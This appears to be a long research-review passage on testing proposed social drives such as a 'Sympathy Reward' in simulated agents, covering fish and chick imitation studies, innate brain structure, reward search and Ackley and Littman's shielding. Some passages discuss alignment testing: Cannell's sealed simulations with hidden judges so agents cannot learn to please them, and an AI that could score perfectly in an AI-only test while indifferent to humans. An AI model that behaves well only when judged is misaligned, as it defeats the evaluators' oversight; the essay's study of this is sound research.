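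$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_s}{2}\cdot\frac{N_1-N_2}{N_1+N_2}$$

where $p_s$ is the share of time a fish spends interacting. In zebrafish it rises from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days. A 24-day-old fish with three others on one side and none on the other therefore turns toward them about 74% of the time. The artificial fish largely followed the same rule under all four kinds of curiosity, and their $p_s$ also rose through the early and middle parts of training.

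The match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because no fixed number of training steps corresponds to a day. The formations also differed, with real fish swimming both in line and side by side and artificial fish swimming mostly in line. McGraw and colleagues attribute this to vision, since a zebrafish has an eye on each side of its head and the artificial fish had a single camera at the front. If each fish was only keeping its companions in view, the position of its eyes or camera determined the group's formation.

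### Chicks that imprint

In imprinting, a newly hatched bird learns a lasting attachment to whatever it sees early in life, normally its mother. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared imprinting in chicks and machines. Each chick hatched in darkness and spent a week alone in a chamber where a screen showed one object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. The 312 machines trained in a virtual copy of the chamber, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and one of three curiosity rewards. They all had the same network design but different random weights.

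In one test, the familiar object appeared on one wall and the other wall was blank. In a harder test, the familiar object appeared from various angles, nearly all of them new, and an unfamiliar object of the same size and color appeared on the opposite wall.

| | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object rather than a blank wall | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
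| Individuals that recognized the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

The machines spent an average of 67% of their time near the object with one version of the curiosity reward, 59% with another and 50%, which is chance, with the third. In the harder test, 21% of the machines reliably preferred the wrong object, which was closer, pixel by pixel, to the picture they had been raised with than the correct object was. Pak and colleagues doubt that the machines' visual networks were at fault, since similar networks can learn to recognize objects from new angles in these surroundings. They suspect the parts that handle memory, decisions and action.

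*Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021), an earlier study from the group, has more useful control runs. It placed ten agents in a fenced field and measured how tightly they clustered, on an index where 1 means random spacing and 0 means that all the agents are in the same spot. Agents raised together scored 0.40, while those raised alone scored 1.19 and largely ignored each other, so the grouping came from experience with companions.

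Lee and colleagues also varied the strength of the curiosity reward. Agents grouped at strengths of 0.1 and 1.0 but not at 0.01. This is close to a reward removal test, and it supports the view that curiosity caused the grouping. The test isn't perfectly clean, though, because agents received the same small penalty for moving at every strength. At 0.01, the curiosity reward may have been too weak to outweigh this penalty.

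In the last experiment, an agent grew up alone with one object that moved at random. The agent later preferred that object to copies with a different color or shape. Although the object was not a companion in any useful sense, the agent's attachment to it looked much like the other agents' attachment to their groupmates.

### Social behavior without a social reward

The artificial fish favored their own group without any social reward, so that behavior alone can't confirm a social drive. If their code had included Sympathy Reward, the same behavior would have looked like evidence that it worked. Every test of a social reward therefore needs a run that removes it but keeps whatever curiosity the agent had. Most comparisons in the hand-written reward studies were with purely selfish agents. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled Possessors, for example, were rewarded only through their own energy level.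 A curious Possessor might sometimes have fed its Partner to see what would happen, which would have reduced the empathic agents' advantage.

In a Stanford study, *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) found something similar with a virtual infant. The infant had two jointed arms and was in a closed room with a caregiver, a pink ball and a green ball. The caregiver was scripted to watch until the infant had pointed at something for five steps, and then to start a game. If the infant pointed at the caregiver, they played hide-and-seek. If it pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver rolled the ball to it, and if it pointed at the green ball, the caregiver threw that ball around the room.

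The infant had no social reward, but it set off a game in 91% of episodes when rewarded for novelty, 87% when rewarded for uncertainty, and 73% when rewarded for surprise. With two rewards for learning progress, meaning improvement in the infant's predictions, it did so in only 42% and 14% of episodes. An infant that acted at random did so in 39%, so the 42% is little evidence that rewarding learning progress makes infants sociable.

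Even the high figures need careful interpretation. The surprise-driven infants used the caregiver to get a toy. They mostly asked for the pink ball and then spent their time knocking it back and forth between their own arms. In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded. When it rarely did, the infants mostly explored their own bodies. The caregiver interested them because it made things happen, and a machine that launched balls at the press of a button might have interested them just as much.

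However, curiosity doesn't always lead agents to each other. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, simulated an experiment in which two people move along a circle they cannot see. Each feels a buzz on touching the other person, a fixed object, or the other's "shadow", which follows that person at a set distance. Both feel the buzz only when they touch each other. Human pairs spend most of their time interacting with each other.

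Agents with only a curiosity reward ended up with no preference for each other over the fixed object or the shadow. Fernando and colleagues explain that an agent's predictions are always limited in some way, so it can find surprises in almost anything. They then tried rewards that depend on a responsive partner. An agent receives one when it repeats a pattern of buzzes it has just felt, or when a pattern it has just made comes back to it. It receives another for a statistical link, in both directions, between what it does and what it feels shortly afterward. Both rewards produced a clear preference for the other agent without giving either agent access to its partner's actions or internal state.

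The second of these rewards also made a new kind of cooperation possible. In one task, only the first agent knew which half of the circle the second agent should be in, and only the first was rewarded when the second went there. The added reward let the first agent steer its partner by interacting with it, and the partner did not cooperate without that reward.

These results are compatible with those from the fish. The white plastic cup contained little to be curious about except other fish, while the circle offered other surprises. The two projects also defined curiosity differently, and Fernando and colleagues' version rewarded some correct predictions as well as mistakes. Timing may matter too, because their curious agents strongly preferred each other for a while around iteration 200. An experimenter who had frozen learning then would have reported that curiosity makes agents social.

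A better test would put curiosity and the proposed drive in conflict. For Sympathy Reward, one could place the agent between a companion that sits quietly in distress and a box that moves unpredictably. An agent driven only by curiosity should attend to the box. If the agent instead attends to the companion and stops when the companion recovers, curiosity is a poor explanation for its behavior.

### How much of a newborn brain is untrained

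The artificial fish and the artificial chicks both began with random weights. The gap between 100% and 37% in the imprinting test is a reason to question whether real fish and chicks do too. Biologists and AI researchers disagree about how much useful wiring an animal has at birth.

Byrnes holds that over 90% of the human brain by volume starts out untrained, but he leaves room for a great deal of innate design in that part. He writes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that the cortex could have 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts and still count as learning from scratch. The genome can also set periods when learning is faster.

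One of his arguments is that different areas of the cortex appear to run roughly the same algorithm, but adults use them for things as different as vision, language and movement. This is easier to explain if the areas began alike and learned from different inputs. He also cites infant research suggesting that the cortex doesn't control eye, face, head and limb movements at birth, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. On this view, the brainstem and hypothalamus must produce any useful behavior a newborn hasn't learned.

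Byrnes is wary of evidence from newborns, including evidence that might support his view. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, or stick out their tongues at anything interesting. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb. Behavior that everyone would call innate can also involve learning. In his hypothetical example, a bird is born able to judge a good song but must learn to sing one by trial and error.

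The 90% figure applies to people. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes says that the telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. So even if he is right, a newborn chick is a less convincing example of an untrained learner than a newborn child.

Anthony Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behavior is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning algorithms. The genome gives animals highly structured brain connections at birth, which also let them learn very fast. But a genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, so it has to hold a compressed set of rules for growing them.

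Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. A small network represents the genome. Given the labels of two neurons in a larger network, it outputs the strength of the connection between them, so a modest set of numbers generates the whole newborn brain. They compressed several standard networks this way by orders of magnitude, and the resulting newborn networks performed nearly as well before any training as trained networks did. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) takes a related approach, but improves the rules for connecting neurons instead of the connections themselves.

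The experiments show that a compact genome could carry a ready-made skill, which weakens one objection to Zador's view. They don't show that real cortex works this way, or that random mutation would find such a genome. A mouse's inborn escape from a looming shadow fits both Zador's view and Byrnes's, since Byrnes accepts any amount of innate behavior in the brainstem. Their disagreement is about whether the much larger learning part of the brain also starts with useful behavior in its connections.

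In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always turned up behind another. The chicks saw this thousands of times in four days and never saw an object stay where it had gone. When tested, all four still waited near the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

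Byrnes discusses three explanations for the chicks' behavior in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*. The chicks' learning algorithm may be strongly biased toward permanent objects, or spontaneous activity in the eye before hatching may have trained it. He suspects instead that an innate brainstem circuit tracks where the chick last saw something worth approaching and doesn't learn from the contrary evidence. All three fit the chicks' behavior, but a simulation would have to model the newborn differently for each.

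*Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (Queen Mary University of London, 2026) adds to the case for innate structure, though of a fairly modest kind. It describes a model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort of animals that can move around soon after birth. These newborns have many inborn preferences for certain colors, sounds and movements. Most are weak and short-lived, but together they can be quite reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one object in ten is the mother hen, and that reddish color, upward movement and changes of speed are each three times as likely in a hen as in anything else. If the cues are independent, one of them raises the chance that the object is a hen from 10% to 25%, and all three raise it to 75%. A chick with these preferences would start learning from far better experiences than a machine that begins by wandering at random.

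Justin Wood's group now attributes some of the innate structure to the body. In a March talk, Samantha Wood (2026) said that perceptual and cognitive abilities emerge when general-purpose networks are coupled with "structured, domain-optimized bodies". The results from the fish with one forward-facing eye were an early hint of this.

### Adding innate parts without adding the answer

If newborn animals start with reflexes and perceptual biases, a correct reward specification could still fail in a wholly untrained learner that lacks them. An agent receives Sympathy Reward only when it is thinking about somebody. A newborn that seldom looks at its companion will seldom receive the signal, and may learn nothing from it in the time available. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem forces attention onto faces and speech, and he worries that curiosity alone would be undirected, so that an agent might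 spend its life finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Fernando and colleagues' curious agents had a mild version of this problem, since they showed no preference for each other over a fixed object.

Byrnes's remedy is to keep random weights in the learning part and write the other innate parts by hand. These would include the reward, some reflexes, a pull toward faces or movement, and perhaps a few numbers that change with experience. His example is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. Adding these parts doesn't compromise a single-lifetime test, because anyone can read what the newborn was given.

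Zador's view makes the test harder. If useful behavior lies in the pattern of millions of connections, nobody can write it by hand, and the experimenter will probably need an outer loop to produce the newborn. A genomic bottleneck limits how much information that loop can store, but a tendency to approach companions and open doors needs very little. One precaution would be to evolve the newborns in worlds without companions, so that selection cannot favor helping. They would be born with decent vision and movement but without the social biases of real animals, which the experimenter would have to add by hand.

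In either case, the experimenter should record each added part before the first run, along with its strength, the animal evidence for it and the age at which it switches off. Otherwise it is too easy to keep adding biases until the agent behaves kindly. An inborn tendency to look at moving things is a reasonable addition, but a reflex that opens the door whenever a companion is stuck is the predicted behavior itself, so adding it would make the test worthless.

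Most cases will fall in between. A pull toward faces brings an agent close to its companions, and being close may be enough for it to bump into the door and open it. The runs with and without Sympathy Reward therefore need the same added parts, so that the comparison shows what the reward itself contributes. If the reward works only when the pull toward faces is present, the pull belongs in the specification, and the claim under test is that the two together produce helping.

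## Experiments that search for a reward but reset the learner

An outer loop can alter only the reward and start every lifetime with random weights, so that no agent can inherit a habit of opening doors. The loop searches for a reward that maximizes the optimal reward objective $J(\eta)$. The reward it finds can still encode specific behaviors.

### Trying every reward on a list

Singh and colleagues ran such a search by brute force in 2009. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed between lifetimes. The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so a reward function was four numbers. The program tried 3,240 sets of them. For each set, it counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry and averaged the count over many lifetimes of Q-learning.

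The winning reward, the one with the thirst penalty, gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. Agents with this reward learned to walk back and forth between the food and the water, although drinking never raised their fitness directly. Agents with rewards that made water more attractive spent less time thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

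A second world has two boxes in place of the food and water. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) discusses it at greater length. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat then or the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing again at each step. Every meal adds one to fitness. The search covered 54,000 rewards, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location.

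In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no reward could raise fitness during those steps. The table compares the best reward with the best one based only on fitness.

| Situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
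| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 more for a half-open box than for anything else it can experience. Agents with this reward therefore spent the foodless half of their lives opening boxes, which an observer would probably have called play, and they were ready when the food arrived. Agents with the fitness-based reward still had to discover that boxes contained food. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, which takes ten steps on average, while agents with the best reward ran between the two boxes, which usually takes fewer. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

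### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

An agent can eat more when its reward is for something other than eating. Singh and colleagues explain this by the limits of the learner. With a long enough life and full information about an unchanging world, an agent rewarded only for food would eventually find the best way to get it, but these agents died long before that point. The candidate rewards included some that copied fitness, so the best candidate could not do worse than those. It did better wherever the learner had a weakness that a different reward could offset.

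Their last experiment gave the learner a severe weakness. A bird lives in a grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it has no memory of which corridors it has just checked. It learns a model of the world by counting what followed each action, and always takes the action that looks best under that model. Its reward is

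$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since it last took action $a$ in situation $s$. The second term is a reward for doing things it has not done recently.

Birds rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. Birds that moved at random caught 60.5, and birds with the best reward caught 408.7. The first group caught so few because their model predicted food wherever they had found it before, so they got stuck. Birds with the best reward, which had $\beta_F = 0.147$ and $\beta_c = 0.989$, moved through the corridors systematically.

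A shaping reward of the kind in Wiewiora's theorem could not have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and here the best policy for a bird rewarded only for food was to stay stuck. Singh and colleagues quote a related point about people from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. They argue that someone who fully understood the world would do best by valuing only the number of their descendants, but that without that understanding, valuing intermediate things such as food and sex gives an evolutionary advantage.

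Sympathy could have a similar origin, as a substitute for working out that help is often repaid. But the example is also a reason to be cautious about treating a reward found by search as a discovery about drives. The bird's novelty weight is nearly seven times its food weight because the bird is forgetful. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would probably need a much smaller novelty weight. In the same way, a search might produce a strong sympathy term only because its agents lived too briefly to learn that companions often repay help.

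### Learning the reward by gradient

Trying every candidate is practical for a reward with four parameters but impractical for a neural network. Zheng and colleagues instead used a gradient method, which calculates which way to adjust each parameter of the reward function. Their reward function is a recurrent network. At each step it takes in the agent's whole life so far, including every situation, action, task reward and end of an episode, and returns one number. The agent learns only from that number, not directly from the task reward.

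Each lifetime starts with a new task and a random policy. The agent acts for a while, and ordinary policy-gradient learning changes its weights $\theta$ so that actions followed by high intrinsic reward become more likely. Since the new weights depend on the reward network's numbers $\eta$, calculus can trace the effect of $\eta$ on what the agent does next:

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G^{\text{life}}_t\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta \theta_t\Big]$$

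This is the meta-gradient. Its last factor is how the agent's current weights would differ if the reward numbers had been slightly different. The middle factor is how that difference would change the probability of the action $a_t$ that the agent took in situation $s_t$. The first factor is the task score the agent collected over the rest of its life. If an action led to a high score, the outer loop adjusts the reward so that it would have taught the agent to take that action more often.

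An exact calculation would have to run back through thousands of weight changes, which is too expensive. The program therefore follows the effect of the reward through only a few updates and estimates the rest of the life with a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function $V_\phi$:

$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

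The terms before the last add up the task reward over the next $n$ steps, and $V_\phi$ predicts the task reward after that, through all the remaining episodes. This prediction lets the outer loop credit a reward function for an episode that went badly but taught the agent something useful for later ones. When Zheng and colleagues instead scored reward functions by single episodes, performance fell in three of their four worlds, since an episode spent trying out a bad object then counted only as a loss.

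### What the learned rewards did

The simplest of the four worlds, Empty Rooms, has an invisible goal that stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves between lifetimes. Reaching it ends the episode. The learned reward led new agents to explore unvisited places until they found the goal, then to go straight back to it in every later episode. Agents learned faster from it than from the task's own reward or from a standard bonus for visiting rarely seen squares. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once agents had found the goal, because every lifetime in the search had contained exactly one goal, whereas the standard bonus continued to encourage it.

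The other worlds contain three objects, A, B and C. In the basic version, A is worth between −1 and 1 in a given lifetime, B is never worth more than 0, and C is never worth less than 0. Agents trained with the learned reward avoided B, tried A and C once each, and then favored the better of the two. In a harder version, which has more than three billion possible states, the agent must first fetch a key. Agents trained on the task's own reward never learned to open a box in this version, while those trained with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible.

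In the last version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still best. Agents' habits became less fixed, and they recovered quickly when the values changed.

These results depended on the reward network's access to past steps. Performance was much worse when the network took in only the current step, as one would expect in worlds where the right action depends on what the agent has already tried.

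### Knowing what to do and knowing how

Zheng and colleagues describe a reward as knowledge of "what" an agent should strive for, and a policy as knowledge of "how" to behave. An agent can use a policy immediately, but it must first learn how to behave from a reward. The reward therefore takes longer to help, but it should survive changes that make the old behavior useless.

They compared their learned rewards with RL² and MAML, two methods that pass on policies. RL² is the recurrent agent from Lange and Sprekeler's bandit experiments. MAML's outer loop searches for starting weights that adapt to a new task after a few updates.

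| Change after the outer loop ended | Learned reward, random newborn | Inherited policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow start, then beat MAML and about equaled RL² | Good from the beginning |
| Left and right swapped, up and down swapped | Still taught agents well | Did poorly |
| Four diagonal moves added | Still taught agents well | Could not be used |
| Q-learning in place of the original algorithm | Still taught agents well | Could not be used |

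The first row illustrates that inheriting behavior is often the better engineering choice. The other three rows support using the middle design to test rewards. An inherited policy is tied to particular movements, so it sent the agent the wrong way when the controls were reversed. The learned reward depended on where the agent ended up, so a new agent with reversed controls could learn from it as easily as an old one. However, these transfer tests all used small grids with three objects and no companions.

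### Behavior written into the reward

The line between what and how is less firm than the table suggests. Take any fixed way of behaving $\pi^*$, which may depend on everything that has happened in the agent's life, and define the reward as

$$r_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi^*(\tau_t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that learns well from this reward ends up copying $\pi^*$, as far as its senses and speed of learning allow. A flexible enough reward function can therefore encode any behavior that the newborn might have inherited, and resetting the weights only delays that behavior until the agent learns it from the reward.

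The learned rewards in the three-object world partly did this. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the reward network favored A in the first episode, C in the second and A again in the third. The reward network compared the two objects, and the agent only had to learn the way to whichever one the network currently favored. Zheng and colleagues point out that their method can be seen as a special case of RL², with the parameters divided between a reward part and a policy part. This is harmless in engineering, but in a test of a social drive it means that the outer loop may have designed most of the agent.

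If the outer loop's score were the number of companions freed, a reward network like this could reward the first step toward the door, then the next step, then touching the handle. The agents would reliably free their companions even though no number in the program represented how the companion feels. Measuring the newborn's behavior with learning switched off would not expose the problem, since a randomly initialized agent does nothing useful however detailed its reward is. Reversing the controls would also miss it, because that test rules out a reward for specific button presses but not a reward for reaching a series of places. A better test is to move the door, or make opening it harmful to the companion, and train new agents with the same frozen reward.

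A second difficulty is that a reward chosen by a search, even a short, readable one, is no longer the reward that somebody proposed. In *Learning To Win, Lose And Cooperate Through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszynski, Hofmann and Wang (2021) used evolution to search for reward signals in the video game Pong. Agents starting from scratch learned to win under some of the resulting rewards, to lose under others and to cooperate under others. Because such a search looks for a reward that produces whatever outcome the experimenter scores, success with cooperation shows only that some reward in the search space teaches agents to cooperate. Showing that a drive proposed in advance does so would be a much stronger result.

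### Limiting what a search can write

Both difficulties are smaller when the experimenter restricts the form of the reward. Choosing one item from a list of 54,000 conveys at most $\log_2 54{,}000$, or about 16 bits. Specifying a route of ten moves, with four choices at each move, takes 20 bits. So the search over rewards for the box world could not have specified an arbitrary ten-move route, even if those rewards could have encoded routes. The bird's reward had two weights, but only their ratio and signs affected its behavior, so it could encode even less information.

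The count leaves out what the experimenters contributed. Singh and colleagues used earlier experience with the box world to choose which values to try, and they ran experiments to set the chance of a box closing so that running between boxes would work better than waiting. A few wrong bits can also do damage, since a bonus for touching doors takes only one number to specify.

The choice of inputs therefore matters at least as much as the amount of information. The rewards in the box world didn't depend on the agent's position, so they could make a half-open box attractive but couldn't lead the agent to it. Each agent had to learn where its boxes were. For a sympathy reward, the equivalent precaution is to give the reward code the companion's apparent feelings but not doors, positions or the agent's last action. It also helps if the reward code is readable. *Genetic Programming for Reward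 Function Search* (2010) describes a search over small programs that mutate and recombine. A person can at least read the winning program line by line, which is hardly possible with the weights of a recurrent network.

The choice of inputs is awkward for Byrnes's proposal because Sympathy Reward depends on what the agent is thinking. In *Reward Function Design*, he names curiosity as one of the few such rewards in the existing literature. Zheng and colleagues' reward network has a very long memory, but it takes in only situations, actions and task rewards, and nothing from inside the policy network. It is therefore still a behaviorist reward by Byrnes's definition. It can encode a rescue route but has no direct access to the signals that Sympathy Reward needs. A search space suited to his proposal would have a few inputs from inside the agent, a fixed formula that combines them, and a handful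 of adjustable strengths.

Such a search should also leave the behavior under test out of its score. An experimenter could tune the strengths for the group's food supply in one set of worlds and then measure helping in others. This is only a partial safeguard, because helpers may gather more food. If the proposed reward's original, untuned values ranked near the top of the list, that gives the proposal some support. If they ranked near the bottom and very different values ranked first, the search has produced a new hypothesis, which needs its own test.

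### Should anyone search for social drives?

The case for searching is that nobody knows how to write these drives down. A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested to Byrnes that worlds with many learning agents, such as the open-source project Metta, might generate social reward functions. The reader thought it might be easier to program constraints on the reward and let an optimizer find a reward that satisfies them than to write the whole thing from scratch. The reader also thought that the field mainly needed theory, and granted that it would be naive to drop agents into a cooperative world and hope for the best.

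In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes raising small societies of AGIs inside sealed simulations, called simboxes, and comparing designs by how intelligent and altruistic the agents turn out to be. Human judges with access to the agents' thoughts and actions would score their altruism. The agents would never receive those scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. At the end of the most demanding tests, one agent would gain enormous power and have to choose between keeping it at everyone else's expense and giving up its own life to bring the others back.

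Cannell would also keep the agents from believing in a god who rewards kindness, because an agent that expected to be judged would have selfish reasons to behave well. He expects altruism scores to fluctuate as agents grow up, since even very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. The judges would therefore need to score each design many times.

The agents in this plan start with largely random networks and a drive for empowerment, which roughly means keeping as much influence over their future as possible. As they mature, concern for others is supposed to take over. To connect the two, Cannell proposes "correlation-guided proxy matching". A crude innate circuit is active at roughly the same times as a better circuit that the agent learns later, and this correlation lets the innate system find the learned circuit and connect to it. His example is that babies are born with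 a face detector that responds to little more than a smiley face, but that is enough to locate the much better face detectors they develop later.

The outer loop in Cannell's plan is a community of engineers who test a design, study it and build a better one, rather than blind evolution. Under the heading *Do you propose using evolutionary simulations to discover other-agent-aligned agents?*, he answers "Nah" and points out that the Wright brothers watched how birds turn and copied the principle, without needing to simulate the evolution of flight.

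Whether Cannell's plan resets the learner depends on which version the engineers run. For risky agents, he would let almost nothing out of the simulation except a score. He intends this as a security measure, but it would also keep learned behavior from reaching the next generation. Elsewhere he suggests extracting the circuits that trained agents use to represent other agents' goals and installing them in later agents as the innate proxy. Those later agents would start with something their predecessors had learned, so a test of their social drives would need to control for it.

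Byrnes thinks reusing circuits is a good idea that may not work. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), he says that his plan and Cannell's are very similar, and that much of their disagreement is about how complicated human drives are. He guesses that social instincts consist of about 30 separate innate reactions, and that Cannell might say about five. Cannell replies that much of the research project is working out, testing and improving these mechanisms in simulation.

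The number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of reactions. If each reaction has ten possible strengths, five reactions give 100,000 combinations, only about twice as many as Singh and colleagues tried. Thirty reactions give $10^{30}$, too many to search exhaustively. A gradient method might still work if the score changes smoothly with the strengths.

Byrnes's main objection would apply even to a perfect search method. Searching a space of possible reward functions is useless if every one of them leads to a dangerous AI, and he calls such a space a "100-dimensional snake pit". He therefore wants theoretical progress first, to find a space in which at least some of the rewards lead to AIs that people should want. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he complains that researchers think too narrowly about what reward functions can look like, so he presumably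 expects most of the obvious spaces to be bad.

The objection is decisive against using search as a substitute for theory, but weaker against using it as a source of evidence for theory, because a failed search can be informative. If a thorough search over some family of rewards never produces helping, in a simple world where the learner can learn to help when rewarded for it directly, that is a good reason to abandon the family. A success is harder to interpret, since the search can only select for what its score measures. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that comes to feel compassion toward other AIs but is indifferent to humans. Such an AI would score perfectly in a simulation populated only by AIs.

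He concedes that theory won't supply everything, because the ideal reward function may have adjustable strengths that are very hard to predict without trial and error. People differ in the strength of their innate drives, he notes, and those at either extreme of almost any drive tend to have serious psychological problems. He wouldn't know how to find the right strengths between those extremes without data, and he considers designing the tests a "terrifyingly hard problem" because the test world will always differ from the real one.

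For Sympathy Reward, an experimenter could study the strength $w$ without selecting a best value. The program would train new learners from scratch at many values of $w$ and plot how much they help at each, much as Singh and colleagues plotted fitness against the thirst penalty. The plot would show how wide a range of $w$ produces helping. People with quite different strengths of sympathy still grow up to help their friends, so a formula that produces helping only within a narrow range is a poor candidate for the human drive, however well it performs at its best value.

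## Experiments in which rewards and behavior are inherited together

In several well-known experiments, the outer loop passes on a reward function together with either a starting policy or everything the parent learned. These experiments do not train new agents from scratch under the finished reward, so the last generation's behavior could come from the reward or from what was inherited with it. Few of them were designed to test a proposed drive, but they come nearest to showing how a social motive might evolve.

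### Ackley and Littman's ecosystem

David Ackley and Michael Littman built the classic example, described in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Their agents live on a grid with edible plants, carnivores, walls, and trees they can hide in. The program calculates no fitness score. Agents that eat enough and avoid danger reproduce, and the others die. Ackley told Kevin Kelly, for the book *Out of Control*, that he chose death as the teacher because he wanted the least informative one possible.

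Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a single number for how good its situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. The action network chooses the moves. It also starts with inherited weights, but learning changes them. The reward at each step is the change in the evaluation:

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent senses at step $t$, and $E$ is the output of the evaluation network. If a nearby plant raises $E$, a step toward the plant brings a positive reward, and the learning rule makes that move more likely in similar situations.

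This reward has the form that Wiewiora's theorem covers, with $\gamma = 1$. An agent that walks up to a plant and back gets a total reward of zero. The evaluation network is therefore closer to an inherited value function than to a reward for eating. The learning rule also uses only the immediate reward, so the inherited weights must already reflect that a distant plant is worth approaching. Byrnes's proposals put less in the genome, because his learners have to learn which situations lead to reward.

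Ackley and Littman did not publish their learning rates or the networks' exact inputs. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world with open code. In their version, each network receives 28 numbers. Most give the distance to the nearest object of each kind in each of four directions, and the rest include the agent's health and energy. With a single layer, the evaluation network has only 28 weights and the action network has 56. With so few weights, one can read the genome directly and check, for example, whether a carnivore to the north raises or lowers $E$.

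The original study compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could do only one. Populations that could do both survived longest, and those that could only learn outlasted those that could only evolve. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each condition 4,000 times, stopping a run when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. The table shows the average number of steps a population survived.

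| | No learning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 905 | 1,015 |
| Evolution | 837 | 1,075 |

Populations that moved at random lasted 864 steps. The effect of evolution depended on whether agents could learn: it shortened survival by about 69 steps when they couldn't and lengthened it by 61 when they could. Evolution also had very little time to work, at 2,000 steps.

Learning alone gave the oddest result. It added 109 steps even though the agents had no evolved goals and their evaluation networks were presumably random. Perhaps almost any learning helps an agent that would otherwise keep walking into the same wall. If so, longer survival with learning is poor evidence that the inherited goals are good. The form of the learner also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, learning alone kept populations alive for 1,149 steps,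 longer than populations with ordinary networks survived with both learning and evolution.

### Shielding

Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far past their original time limit, and it survived for millions of steps before dying out. At first, agents learned to approach plants because their inherited evaluation networks rewarded it. Later generations approached plants from birth, as the Baldwin effect predicts. Selection preserved useful behavior in the inherited action network while the evaluation network became badly adapted. The good action network protected the bad evaluation network from selection, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding.

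Suppose a mutation reverses the evaluation of carnivores, so that approaching one is rewarded and escaping one is slightly punished. In an early population this would probably be fatal, because a newborn with no useful habits would learn to walk toward carnivores. In a later population, newborns already turn away as soon as a carnivore comes into view. If carnivores are rare and learning is slow, the agent has offspring long before it unlearns this habit. Selection therefore hardly acts on the mutation, and others like it can accumulate.

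The same could happen to Sympathy Reward in an outer loop that evolves both the starting policy and the strength $w$. Once newborns open doors by instinct, $w$ can drift to zero or below with little effect on survival. If the reward had been slowly teaching agents to stop opening doors, removing it might even make them more helpful. Someone reading the code could spot a negative $w$, but a similar change in a large reward network would be very hard to see.

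The controls on the learner described earlier can reveal shielding. If newborns help even when learning is switched off, but randomly initialized agents never learn to help from the last generation's reward, then the inherited behavior has persisted after the drive to help was lost.

The evidence for shielding comes from a single population, so we don't know how common it is. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave shielding for future work. Ackley and Littman reported such effects after more than three million steps, about 1,500 times the length of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's runs. But shielding only requires that selection can produce useful behavior without help from a reward, as it can in the Kempner Institute's foraging agents.

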